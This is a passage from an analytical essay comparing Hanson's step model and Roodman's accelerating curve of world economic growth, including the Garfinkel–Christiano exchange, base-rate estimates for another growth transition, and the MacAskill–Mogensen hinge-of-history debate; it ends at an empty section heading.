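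Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, grants that there are no very strong reasons to expect the regimes to follow a pattern in their timing or speed. He still finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess, and notes that a history of distinct regimes leaves open the possibility of another. His argument supports the general conclusion that growth could jump again, but not a doubling time of two weeks.

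Another objection is that the model is too flexible. Both versions fit eight adjustable numbers to 54 data points, only a few of which are from the foraging era. The test on data up to 1900 partly answers this objection, because it gave almost the same industrial doubling time without the twentieth century, which would be unlikely if the model were only fitting quirks in the data.

Hanson also doesn't say what kind of random error he expects around his curves. He chose the curves that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output, and noticed that the remaining errors came in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Between 1 and 500 CE, for example, De Long's output rises by 8%, while an economy doubling every 909 years would grow by 46%. When errors run in the same direction for centuries, 54 data points contain much less information than 54 independent ones. The CES formula's total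 squared error is only 8.5% smaller than the plain sum's, which is weak evidence for preferring it when the choice changes the next doubling time from possibly four years to about two weeks. Deciding between steps and a smooth curve also requires a proper account of these errors.

Roodman objects that, if we take the equations literally, each part grows at a constant rate for all time, so farming and industry must already have existed in some tiny form among our ape-like ancestors. In two million BCE, the farming part would have been about 10^660 times smaller than when it took over, far less than one person's output. Hanson reasonably answers that a new regime may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The equations would then describe each regime only after it had begun. They would not explain why it began, or whether another would begin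 at some larger size.

Roodman also extends the pattern further than Hanson did. If each new regime grows more than a hundred times as fast as the last and ends after a similar number of doublings, the regimes shorten so quickly that an endless series of them would reach infinite output at a finite date. Separate steady regimes can therefore lead to the same impossible result as a continuously accelerating curve, unless something stops the series.

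### Hanson's later test on prehistory

In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson kept the forecast but stated it more loosely. He expects a change within a century or so that takes less than five years and leads to an economy doubling every month or faster.

He also proposed testing his model against the distant past. Many archaeologists had described a revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago. Hanson said his model instead predicts that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until it nearly reached the full farming-era rate about 5,000 years ago, much as it accelerated between 1600 and 1900. In support, he cited a study that dated stone-tipped spears to 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later sites.

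These finds are evidence against a sudden change in behaviour, but they don't measure population or output. The prediction also conflicts with his own fit from 2000, in which the change from foraging to farming was sharp. He now expected it to be about as smooth as the change from farming to industry. If farming had the same transition power as industry, its weight would take about 60,000 years to rise from 10% to 90%, instead of 2,400. A change that gradual would make the fast-growing foragers of Wyoming and Colorado less surprising, but it would also mean that growth was speeding up for tens of thousands of years before farming took over.

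## Did growth speed up along a single curve?

If growth sped up as gradually as Hanson later suggested, foraging, farming and industry may not need to be treated as separate regimes. One rule linking growth to the size of the economy might cover all three.

The best-known rule of this kind is a formula that the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted to two thousand years of world population in 1960. It predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman takes the Friday the 13th date as a sign that they meant the prediction as a joke, but they had a serious argument for the formula.

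If two villages each grow by 1% a year, they also grow by 1% a year when we count them together, whether or not they have any contact. Exponential growth therefore needs no theory of how people affect one another. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people do affect one another's growth. They compete for resources, which slows it, and they copy one another's innovations, which speeds it up. If copying matters more than competition, a larger population should grow at a higher percentage rate:

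growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant, and B is the scale effect. If B = 0, growth is exponential. If B = 1, the growth rate doubles whenever y doubles. If B = 0.5, each doubling of y raises the growth rate by about 41%.

### When the 1960 formula failed

Von Foerster and his colleagues found a B of about 1. With B = 1, population is inversely proportional to the time left before the infinite date, so it doubles each time the remaining time halves. The table below compares a simplified version of their curve with the population figures that Roodman uses. The simplified curve has B set to exactly 1 and its starting point set to the actual population in 1960.

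| Year | Curve reaching infinity in November 2026 | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.4 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 1990 | 5.6 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.7 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 12 billion | 6.9 billion |
| 2019 | 27 billion | 7.6 billion |

For a while, population grew faster than the curve. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the curve's was 1.7%. The rate dropped below the curve's in the mid-1970s, and population itself fell below the curve about ten years later. Growth has since slowed to about 1% a year, which implies a population of roughly 8.2 billion in 2026.

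The formula was wrong about direction as well as size, because it required population growth to speed up as population rose, and growth halved instead. Some later researchers kept applying it to population, while others, including Roodman, applied it to output, whose growth has slowed less. Roodman prefers output because he thinks it better reflects a society's capacity to innovate. That is sensible, but the formula's failure for population is a reason to be more suspicious of it when applied to output.

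### Why the formula reaches infinity

An economy that follows the equation with B above 0 reaches infinite size at a finite date, however small B is. To see why, let u = y^(−B). As y rises, u falls, and it reaches zero when y becomes infinite. By the chain rule,

du/dt = −B × y^(−B−1) × dy/dt.

The growth equation gives dy/dt = s × y^(1+B). When we substitute this, the powers of y cancel:

du/dt = −B × s.

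So u falls at a constant speed. It starts at y₀^(−B), where y₀ is the present size of the economy, and therefore reaches zero after

T = y₀^(−B) / (B × s) = 1 / (B × current growth rate).

The last step uses the fact that the current growth rate is s × y₀^B.

Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55 for GWP. If output is growing at 3% a year, the curve reaches infinity in about 61 years (1 / (0.55 × 0.03)). Each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. The first takes 19 years, the second 13, the third 9 and the fourth 6, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 61 years. Growth would pass Davidson's threshold of 30% a year only about six years before output became infinite.

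Roodman's central date for infinite output is 2047, 28 years after his data end in 2019. By the same formula, output would have to start out growing at 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year, to reach infinity by then, but world output grew by 2.9% in 2019.

The formula ignores random shocks and depreciation (the gradual loss of tools, skills and knowledge). Roodman's full model includes both, but they explain little of the difference. Putting his fitted values into the formula moves the date when the economy becomes infinite only two or three years earlier. The date is so early mainly because his fitted curve implies that an economy of 2019's size grows about 7% a year, more than twice the actual rate.

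### Kremer's regression and Roodman's random shocks

The economist Michael Kremer put the equation to a statistical test in 1993, as part of a theory in which more people produce more ideas. He had no output series that went back far enough, so he assumed that income per person stayed constant and used population, starting a million years ago. For each pair of neighbouring dates, he compared the average growth rate with the population at the start. Using data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. (The standard error measures statistical imprecision, and an estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the true value if the model is right.)

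Kremer's estimate implies an earlier doomsday than von Foerster's. Population grew by about 1.9% a year in the 1950s, and B = 1.22 implies that, from there, population would become infinite around 2000.

Roodman objects that Kremer's regression handles chance inconsistently. If growth depends on population size, a plague that kills a tenth of the population also slows later growth, so its effects build up over the following century. An early invention has lasting effects in the other direction. Kremer's method instead adds one random error to each interval, as if the shocks within it had no effect on later growth.

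In Roodman's model, shocks arrive continuously and feed into all subsequent growth. Informally, his equation is

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock,

where δ, which he estimates to be slightly negative, is the rate of depreciation. He adapted the mathematics from models that economists use for financial prices. To keep the equation solvable, he had to let B determine how the size of the shocks changes as the economy grows, and he acknowledges that this may misstate how random history has been.

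Roodman tested both methods on simulated histories in which he had set B to 0.55. Estimates from Kremer's method varied nearly three times as much as those from Roodman's, but on average they were too high by only 0.02. This suggests that the method alone doesn't explain why Kremer's B is so large. When Roodman applied his model to population from 10,000 BCE to 2019, he estimated B at 0.56. The period probably matters more, since Kremer's data stopped just before birth rates fell around the world.

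For GWP since 10,000 BCE, Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well two models fit the same data, firmly rejects constant exponential growth. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063.

The fitted model puts the probability of never reaching infinity, starting from 2019, at about 1 in 10^69, although he had hoped that adding chance would make infinity possible but avoidable. That probability holds only if the equation is correct and stays correct forever, so it is not a sensible estimate of what will happen.

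The model allows for much more chance variation in the past. Roodman ran it forward many times, starting from the level of output in 10,000 BCE. In one set of twenty simulated histories, output reached infinity by 3000 BCE in one and had not done so by 5000 CE in others. The median date for reaching infinity was 1527. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, so the curve broadly describes the past twelve thousand years well.

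### How much the estimates move

Roodman repeated the analysis with different periods and data.

| Data | B | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
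| Preferred data, with uncertain figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred data, with uncertain figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's data, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

B stays well above zero in every row, but using annual figures after 1950 moves the date from 2047 to 2073. Roodman prefers figures ten years apart because output tends to return to trend after a boom or recession, and these short-term reversals would lower the model's estimate of the scale effect. His reason is good, but a forecast that depends this much on the spacing of the data is fragile.

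The date at which the curve reaches infinity also moves later as new data are added. It is 2031 using the preferred series up to 2000, and 2047 using data up to 2019. De Long's series gives a date that has already passed.

Starting a million years ago causes another problem. With annual figures after 1950, the model gives a 98% chance that an economy starting from the output of a million years ago would never take off. Roodman suggests that humanity may have been lucky, in which case people would be here to study growth only because it took off, or that the model may be badly incomplete. He suspects that language changed how ideas spread and mildly prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, long after language evolved.

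The rows with lowered and raised figures are less reassuring than they look, because they don't show what happens if a single important estimate, such as the population in 1 CE, is wrong. Roodman multiplied every figure by an amount that depended on its uncertainty, so the oldest fell to 37% of their original value or rose to 272%, but neighbouring figures moved together. The rows therefore show only what happens if all the ancient estimates are too high or all are too low.

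### Where the curve goes wrong

Roodman checked whether the curve could have predicted the Industrial Revolution. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the years that followed. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated this for 1870 and 1913, each time using all the earlier data, and actual output was again above the 90th percentile.

Three results in a row above the 90th percentile suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern, as Roodman concludes, though a single result at the 95th could easily be chance. His statistical checks also support this, because the preferred model's errors are correlated from one date to the next, and independent shocks should not be.

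Since 1960, the errors have been in the opposite direction. Each successive observation falls lower in the range the model predicts, and in the tests that use only earlier data, the values since 1990 are all low. The table below compares average growth over each period with the growth rate that the curve gives for the economy's size at the start of that period, based on Roodman's preferred estimates.

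| Period | Growth on the fitted curve at the start | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

Actual growth was far above the curve in the 1960s and has been below it since the 1980s. Total output still looks close to the curve on a graph covering twelve thousand years, because the earlier surplus offsets the shortfall since. The mismatch appears much sooner in growth rates, which have stayed between 3% and 4% for decades, while on the curve they would have doubled.

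The curve also fits income per person badly. Roodman estimates B at 1.70 for world income per person and 0.95 for France, with large standard errors. When he starts the fitted models in 10,000 BCE, the median simulation for each reaches infinite income by 6600 BCE. Income per person hardly changed for thousands of years and then rose steeply, and a single accelerating curve can't easily fit both periods.

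He had expected some trouble here, because population growth holds income down in a Malthusian economy, so a model of income needs at least two quantities that affect each other. That explains the failure, but it also limits what one can conclude from the success with GWP. The smooth GWP curve covers two quite different periods. Growth came mainly from rising population until about 1800, and rising income contributed much of it afterward.

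### How Roodman reads an infinity

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He treats an infinity as a sign that someone has applied a formula outside the range where it works, following Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who studied similar curves in 2001. Something that the formula can safely leave out at low growth rates must become important before the date when the formula gives infinite output.

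Roodman suggests three such omissions. The equations treat innovation as continuous and let every new idea spread instantly, but real inventions take time to adopt. With delays, output could become enormous without becoming infinite. The model also fixes the share of output that people invest, although they would surely change it in an economy doubling every few months. Finally, the model leaves out limits on the flow of energy and natural resources. When he added resource depletion to a related simulation, explosive growth turned into a collapse.

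The first omission is the weakest reason to reject the forecast. Long before infinity, Roodman's simplest version of the curve, without shocks, reaches $500 trillion in 2037, nearly seven times the output of 2019, and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. An economy could fall far short of these figures and still grow faster than any in history.

He therefore takes the infinity only as a sign of instability, which could end in either acceleration or collapse. This is a reasonable way to read the mathematics, but it drops the date and size of the explosion, which were most of what made the curve a forecast. The remaining claim is that larger economies tend to grow faster, and the last fifty years are the main evidence against it. The claim also becomes hard to test if both a boom and a collapse would count in its favour.

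### Garfinkel's challenge

In September 2020, three months after Roodman's paper, the researcher Ben Garfinkel posted *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He questioned whether growth had been accelerating from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He accepted that it had sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but doubted that this continued an older trend. He thought that a one-off transition lasting a few centuries fitted the evidence at least as well.

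This comparison differs from Roodman's. His test rejects a growth rate that stayed constant for all twelve thousand years, which almost nobody defends, but not a rate that was constant for most of that time and then moved to a new level.

To separate these possibilities, Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to pre-industrial population data, up to 1700. He found that B was not significantly above zero, with a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data are compatible with a constant growth rate. He put little weight on this result because he thinks the population figures are mostly guesswork. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

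He also collected radiocarbon studies of prehistoric populations in different regions. Several show a surge of growth in a particular millennium, which the archaeologists typically link to the start of intensive farming there. If the surges came at different times in different regions, the smooth rise in the world total could be the sum of many local revolutions.

Garfinkel also finds separate revolutions plausible because the economies were so different. Nomadic foragers could not accumulate much capital, while farmers could keep draught animals and improve their land. Farming societies, unlike industrial ones, depended on plants and muscles for energy and had almost no organised research. He doubts that one equation with fixed constants could describe all these economies.

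### Roodman's and Christiano's replies

Roodman replied in the comments that Garfinkel was partly testing the wrong number. Garfinkel had defined the hypothesis as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, which means B = 1. But any B above zero makes growth accelerate and eventually reach infinity, so evidence against B = 1 doesn't refute the curve. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question and said his document mixed the two.

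Garfinkel's range for B, from −0.2 to 0.5, excludes Kremer's 1.22 but includes values such as 0.4 that would still lead to infinity. It also overlaps with Roodman's estimate for population, 0.56 with a standard error of 0.07. The data up to 1700 are therefore compatible with either constant growth or a moderate acceleration. Garfinkel later proposed that, with perfect data, he would count the hypothesis as consistent with the pre-industrial record only if B were not significantly below 0.5, and his own result is borderline by that standard.

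Roodman also asked for an explicit account of the errors. Any curve fits any history if we can attribute every miss to chance, so a fair comparison must state how large the random shocks are and whether they persist. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes and thought the regional radiocarbon studies were the best part of Garfinkel's document. But he knew of no simple equation that would generate such episodes from the state of the economy at the time.

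Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave a simpler argument that growth was not constant before the Industrial Revolution. Output grew about fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous ten thousand years, it would have multiplied by 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000. In Roodman's figures, it multiplied by only 49. So growth must have been faster after 1 CE than before, unless the figures are badly wrong.

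Christiano pointed out that if the figure for 1 CE were too low, and the economy only doubled between then and 1500, his calculation would give about a hundredfold growth in the earlier period, which is far more plausible. He accepted that an error of this size, at the upper end of HYDE's range, was possible and that the standard figures for these centuries were mostly unreliable. His result therefore depends heavily on the figure for 1 CE, which the calculation can't confirm.

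He still preferred the curve, partly because it is simpler. A model with three separate exponential regimes needs a growth rate for each and the timing of the changes between them, and extra constants make it easier to fit any data. He also thought the better evidence from after 1500 clearly favoured continuous acceleration, since growth rose over several centuries rather than jumping from one steady rate to another.

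Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries would also produce a gradual rise, especially as new methods spread unevenly around the world. The exchange of crops after Europeans reached the Americas may also have added a burst of population growth that had little to do with the long-run trend, since potatoes and maize could feed more people in the Old World without any new invention there. These centuries therefore fit both a single curve and a transition, and better data on them might not settle which is right.

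On the regional surges, Christiano said he had tried models of continuous growth plus random shocks, and that single runs often looked like two different exponential curves joined together. Someone who expects a revolution could therefore find one in a history that had none. Garfinkel conceded that he didn't know whether archaeologists identify "intensive" farming partly by the population growth that followed it. He thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data were useless for this purpose.

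They also disagreed about what the many differences between farming and industrial societies show. Garfinkel listed energy, transport, education, finance, law, attitudes to commerce and organised research. Christiano replied that the more causes there are, the smoother the change should be, unless something made them all shift together. Garfinkel thought that one change could have set off the next, as in the economic historian Robert Allen's account of England, where trade raised wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worthwhile, and cheap coal powered them. That would explain why the changes clustered, but Garfinkel admitted that such stories are never fully satisfying.

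### What evidence could separate a curve from steps

The two descriptions differ most in their predictions for growth before 1500. If growth followed a single curve with B at 0.55, the growth rate should have risen nearly eightfold as population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 168 million in 1 CE. If farming instead had one characteristic growth rate, growth should have sped up when farming spread and changed little afterwards. Reliable population figures for a handful of ancient dates would help a lot in deciding between them.

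Regions that had no contact with one another could provide separate tests, because each would have its own population size and growth rate. Roodman considered this but gave up because McEvedy and Jones offer only seven estimates for the Americas up to 1500. We can get a hint of what such a test might find from the radiocarbon study of Wyoming and Colorado. Growth of 0.041% a year for seven thousand years multiplies a population by about 18. With B = 0.55, the growth rate should have risen almost fivefold over that time, yet a constant rate was enough to summarise the whole period. But these foragers exchanged ideas with people elsewhere in the Americas, so their own numbers are a poor measure of the population whose ideas could have affected their growth.

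The modern figures are much better, but how strongly they count depends on when we expect accelerations to happen. One participant in the discussion of Garfinkel's post pointed out that fifty years of steady growth are a tiny part of the record if accelerations are equally likely in any year, but count for much more if accelerations tend to come after a certain number of doublings. World output doubled about 2.4 times between 1970 and 2019, as many times as in the first 7,500 years of Roodman's series. Supporters of the curve have to count in doublings, because growth in their model depends on the size of the economy rather than the date, so the recent lack of acceleration is substantial evidence against the curve.

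In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth. That seems right for the period up to about 1970. The record rules out a constant growth rate over the whole twelve thousand years, and it gives little evidence that B is 1 or more for output. It does not show whether growth was already accelerating before 1500. Better ancient figures could settle that question, but they would not show whether the steady growth since the 1970s is a pause in the acceleration or the end of it.

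## What can past accelerations tell us about the next one?

Forecasters can ask how often growth has sped up even if they can't tell whether it did so in steps or along a smooth curve. This approach, the argument from precedent, has three premises: growth regimes have changed before, people at the time didn't foresee the changes, and we know of nothing that shows the present regime is the last. If all three are true, another change is possible even if nobody can say what would cause it.

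The Industrial Revolution clearly changed the growth rate. It is less certain that farming did, because the radiocarbon record from Wyoming and Colorado suggests that forager populations there grew about as fast as early farming populations elsewhere.

People in 1700 did not foresee industrial growth, but they had no figures for world output, so their failure is weak evidence that modern forecasters would also miss an acceleration. It does show that growth can speed up without a widely recognised warning.

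The premise that nothing marks the present regime as final reflects ignorance, and economists who think they know why growth has been steady may reject it. But steadiness alone isn't a good reason to reject it. A villager in 1500 could have pointed to thousands of years of slow growth, a much longer record than the 150 years of steady growth in today's richest countries.

### Choosing what to count

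Forecasting from precedent means taking the outside view, which starts from how often similar things have happened and ignores the details of the present case. For example, someone planning a new kitchen may predict the finishing date better by asking how long other people's kitchens took than by adding up the tasks. Roodman defends simple models of long-run growth on these grounds, citing the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed that this kind of information can improve forecasts.

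The main difficulty is choosing which past cases to compare with a century of world growth. Roodman warns against arguing over which view is the most "outside", since Hanson's steps, Roodman's own curve and the growth of bacteria could all qualify. Bacteria in a dish multiply at a steady rate until they run out of food, which is a precedent for stagnation.

If there have been two transitions in the last 12,000 years, to farming and to industry, they have happened on average once every 6,000 years. That rate gives a rough estimate of 100/6,000, or about 2%, for the chance of another in any given century.

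Now suppose that we count doublings of output instead of years. Hanson's model has about 26 doublings since two million BCE, or one transition for every 13. At 3% growth, output doubles every 23 years, so a century contains about 4.3 doublings. The chance of at least one transition is then

1 − (1 − 2/26)^(100/23) = 29%.

These two results differ in both the period they cover and the clock they use. The table below separates the two choices, using Roodman's fifteen and a half doublings for the shorter period.

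| Clock | Chance per century, counting from 2,000,000 BCE | Chance per century, counting from 10,000 BCE |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.01% | 1.7% |
| Doublings of output | 29% | 45% |

The right-hand column overstates the chance on both clocks because its count starts shortly before the first transition. The left-hand column doesn't have this problem, but it relies on guesses about how many people lived two million years ago.

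### Years or doublings?

Counting years would make sense if accelerations depended on things people don't control, such as changes in climate or human evolution. These may well have mattered most while people lived by foraging. Counting doublings makes more sense if accelerations come from what people discover and build, because a century now contains far more trade, research and experiment than a century in 5000 BCE, and so more chances for the growth rate to change.

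The timing of the two transitions is also a reason not to measure time in years. If transitions were equally likely in every year since two million BCE, the chance that both would fall in the last 12,000 years would be about 1 in 28,000. Measured in doublings, the transitions are spread fairly evenly, coming after about 9 and 17 of the 26 doublings.

Another option is to count people, assuming that each person has the same chance of starting a transition. *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) uses a conservative estimate that at least 100 billion people have lived so far. Two transitions among 100 billion people is one for every 50 billion. If this century adds 10 billion births, the chance of a transition is about 18%.

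Doublings or people therefore seem better to count than years. But that judgment depends on a view about what causes accelerations, so the calculation can't leave causes aside completely.

### Ignorance as a starting point

Davidson gives three arguments that explosive growth is plausible. Only the argument from precedent, which he calls the "ignorance story", doesn't need a model of the economy. From the historical trends alone, he would not confidently rule out explosive growth by 2100 or confidently expect it. He treats this as a starting point that theory may shift in either direction.

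The base rates support his claim that 120 years of steady growth can't rule out a further rise. If transitions happen once every 6,000 years, the chance of seeing none in 120 years is 98%. If they happen once every 13 doublings of output, the chance of seeing none since 1900 is about two-thirds, because output has doubled only about five times since then. A long steady period is therefore likely whether or not another transition is coming.

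In his exchange with Garfinkel, Christiano defended a similar view. He thinks accelerations happen somewhat randomly, on a timescale that depends on the current growth rate, so each doubling of output brings a significant chance of one. From the historical record he concludes only "maybe, maybe not". He thinks this is still an important lesson for people who assume that the future will resemble the recent past, and a reason to look at what is happening in technology.

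Christiano suggested testing whether the wait for an acceleration is usually a small multiple of the current doubling time. The dates given earlier for tenfold rises in the growth rate allow a rough version of this test. On Roodman's figures, the rise from 0.03% to 0.3% took 2.6 doubling times at the initial rate, and the rise from 0.3% to 3% took 4.1. Davidson's dates give 2.8 and 2.2 for the same two rises.

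Christiano's rule therefore fits the past quite well but the present less well. At 3% growth, the same multiples imply a wait of 50 to 95 years. If growth reached 3% around 1950, as in Roodman's table, it should reach 30% between about 2010 and 2045. If it reached 3% shortly after 1900, as Davidson says, it should have reached 30% by the 1960s. Christiano allows for some of this, since he thinks decades of stagnation should make us think further stagnation is more likely.

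### If the smooth curve is wrong

Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, and used Roodman's curve to support that view. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he asks what would happen to his case if better data showed that growth had not accelerated continuously. He expects that a good replacement for the curve would still imply a good chance of explosive growth this century. On Hanson's projections, the economy might reach its limits somewhat later than on Roodman's curve, possibly in the twenty-second century.

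Karnofsky uses the historical record mainly to argue against demanding exceptionally strong evidence for forecasts that AI will transform the economy this century. Some people demand it because such a transformation would break a pattern of constant growth. He replies that constant growth is itself recent, whether earlier growth accelerated in steps or along a curve. He admits that his case would be somewhat weaker if it had to rely on steps.

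His reply works against anyone who treats 2% or 3% growth as a law of nature. But it only removes a reason to dismiss such forecasts. Forecasters still have to give evidence that AI will have this effect.

Hanson's step model and Roodman's curve both point to faster growth, but they aren't independent evidence for it, because they were fitted to much the same history and the same two accelerations drive both results. Other descriptions of that history don't predict when the next acceleration would come. Garfinkel mentions a common story in which growth slowed within each era until a breakthrough let it surge. He thinks it more likely that growth varied irregularly within each era, below a rough ceiling on how fast that kind of economy could grow. On either account, another breakthrough could raise growth again.

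Christiano sees a problem with using such accounts to argue that another acceleration is unlikely. A theory of what revolutions require might give us reason to think those conditions no longer exist. But if the theory is only that revolutions sometimes happen for complicated reasons, we are about as ignorant as before.

### How much weight can two cases bear?

Two past transitions provide little evidence about how often they happen. If transitions occur at random with a fixed chance per doubling, the standard 95% range for the probability of another this century is 4% to 70%, with a central estimate of 29%. If farming didn't speed up growth, only one past transition remains, and the central estimate falls to 16%.

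The two transitions may also have had nothing in common. Base rates can still work for events with many different causes. Insurers can predict how many houses will burn down in a year, even though some fires start with candles and others with faulty wiring, because they have records of thousands of fires and can check whether the rate is stable. Two transitions are too few to check this, so a forecast based on them depends mostly on the assumption that the rate stays the same.

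The lack of acceleration in recent decades is a bigger problem for Roodman's curve, on which growth rises with every doubling of the economy, than for the base-rate argument. If transitions come once every 13 doublings on average, there is about an 83% chance of seeing none in the 2.4 doublings between 1970 and 2019. The base-rate argument is consistent with this evidence because it implies so little about any particular doubling, which also makes it hard to refute.

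Growth can also shift to a slower regime. A future historian might see the slowdown since the 1960s as the start of one. If we count every lasting change in the growth rate, the record supports expecting another change more strongly than it supports expecting faster growth. Davidson accepts that the argument applies in both directions, and concludes that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible.

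A slowdown would also reduce the chance of another acceleration if that chance depends on how many times output doubles rather than how many years pass. At 1% growth, output doubles only every 70 years, and the chance of an acceleration falls from 29% to about 11% a century.

We can't infer the size of the next acceleration from any of these probabilities. A rise in growth from 3% to 6% would be a major event in economic history, but would fall far short of explosive growth. To forecast 30% growth, we must also assume that the next rise will be about as large as earlier ones. We have even less evidence for that assumption than we have about the timing.

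Roodman responds to this uncertainty by focusing on extreme outcomes. His model gives an infinite average for future output, so a forecaster who gives it even a tiny weight and otherwise expects stagnation will also get an infinite average. The arithmetic is correct, but the infinite average comes from a formula that he agrees must fail before output becomes infinite. A more modest conclusion is that a small chance of enormous growth can matter a lot for planning, even if stagnation is more likely.

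### Would this century be too special?

A different kind of objection is that we should be suspicious of any argument that we live at an exceptional time. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", meaning its most dangerous and decisive period. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that this is quite unlikely. He measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then, rather than investing them for later. He asks whether we are among the most influential people who will ever live, in a civilisation that goes on to settle other stars.

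MacAskill starts from the principle that, before looking at the evidence, you should treat yourself as randomly chosen from everyone who ever lives. If a trillion trillion people are to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in a hundred million.

He compares the situation to dealing a pack of cards and finding them in perfect order. You would suspect that nobody had shuffled the pack. Similarly, if we conclude that we live at the most influential time ever, our reasoning is more likely to be mistaken than correct. Raising the probability of that claim from one in a hundred million to one in ten would take evidence that is about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For a clinical trial result that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance,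 that factor is about three.

Someone could use this argument against forecasts of explosive growth, since a century in which the economy changed that much would probably be influential. Christiano mostly dismisses such arguments because he thinks the history of growth already makes another acceleration reasonably likely.

MacAskill regards fast growth as the strongest argument against his own position. Growth at anything like today's rate can't continue for ten thousand years, so we live in an unusual period whatever happens next. Inventions also come faster in such a period, so it is more likely to include one that determines the long-run future. He accepts that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but sees no strong reason to single out this century.

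Mogensen objects that the claim MacAskill is testing already assumes a long future. Parfit thought our time was decisive partly because humanity might not survive it. Allowing for that possibility raises the starting probability enormously, because the average must then include futures in which few people are still to come. If N million people are still to come, the starting probability is the average of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N.

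If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. Mogensen points out that this is more than thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion. This is still low, but evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8,600, rather than ten million, would raise it to one in ten.

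MacAskill had made the argument differently in a 2019 blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* He estimated that civilisation could expect at least a million more centuries, and put the chance that ours was the most influential at one in a million. He later added a note calling that version "very poorly stated" and directing readers to the revised one.

Much of the improbability also comes from being early, which we already know we are if humanity has a long future. If a trillion trillion people follow us, the chance of being among the first 100 billion or so is about one in ten trillion. Once we accept that we are early, we can't count the full improbability again as evidence against living at an influential time. Early history might be more influential than the rest, for instance because everyone still lives on one planet. MacAskill agrees that this should raise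 our estimate considerably, though not enough to make his hinge claim likely.

MacAskill's second argument is that people's ability to do good has grown over time, mainly because they have learned more about science and morality, so people in later centuries will probably be more influential than we are. Mogensen replies that MacAskill mostly compares earlier periods with the present and gives little evidence that influence rose steadily in between. The comparison also implies that we are the most influential people so far, which is the kind of claim we should doubt under MacAskill's starting principle.

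Even if MacAskill is right about influence, his argument counts much less against another acceleration. A third growth transition could happen this century without making it the most influential century ever, just as the Industrial Revolution didn't make the nineteenth century the last important one. The future also has room for far fewer doublings of economic output than people. On the assumptions behind Karnofsky's calculation about atoms, output can double only about 234 more times before it reaches an impossible size. At 3% growth, this century would contain about four of those doublings, so the prior chance that it includes any particular one, such as the fastest, would be nearly 2%.

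## Why did growth speed up?

Base rates can't show whether the conditions behind past accelerations still hold, because that depends on what caused them. The main theory that covers both the farming and industrial accelerations is a feedback loop between ideas, output and population. Other explanations apply only to the Industrial Revolution and attribute it to something that changed in Europe around the eighteenth century. The cause matters for forecasts because a loop that has stopped can start again if something restores the missing part, while a one-off change may never recur.

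### Ideas, output and people

The loop depends on the fact that many people can use the same idea at once, a property that the economist Paul Romer put at the centre of growth theory in 1990. Any number of farmers can use the same plough design, though only one can use a particular plough at a time. An economy that doubles its land, tools and workers can therefore double its output using the ideas it already has. If its technology improves as well, output more than doubles.

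The economist Simon Kuznets pointed out in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. If one person in a million makes a useful discovery each year, 5 million people make 5 discoveries and 500 million make 500. Once the discoveries have spread, everyone in the larger population can use all 500.

In a Malthusian economy, the extra output supports a larger population, which keeps the old discoveries and makes more new ones.

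Ester Boserup gave a different reason for linking population to technology, arguing in 1965 that people adopt new farming methods when crowding forces them to. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, objects that rising income should then have weakened the pressure to invent, yet invention sped up as income rose. In his own theory, more people make more discoveries even without that pressure.

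### Kremer's derivation

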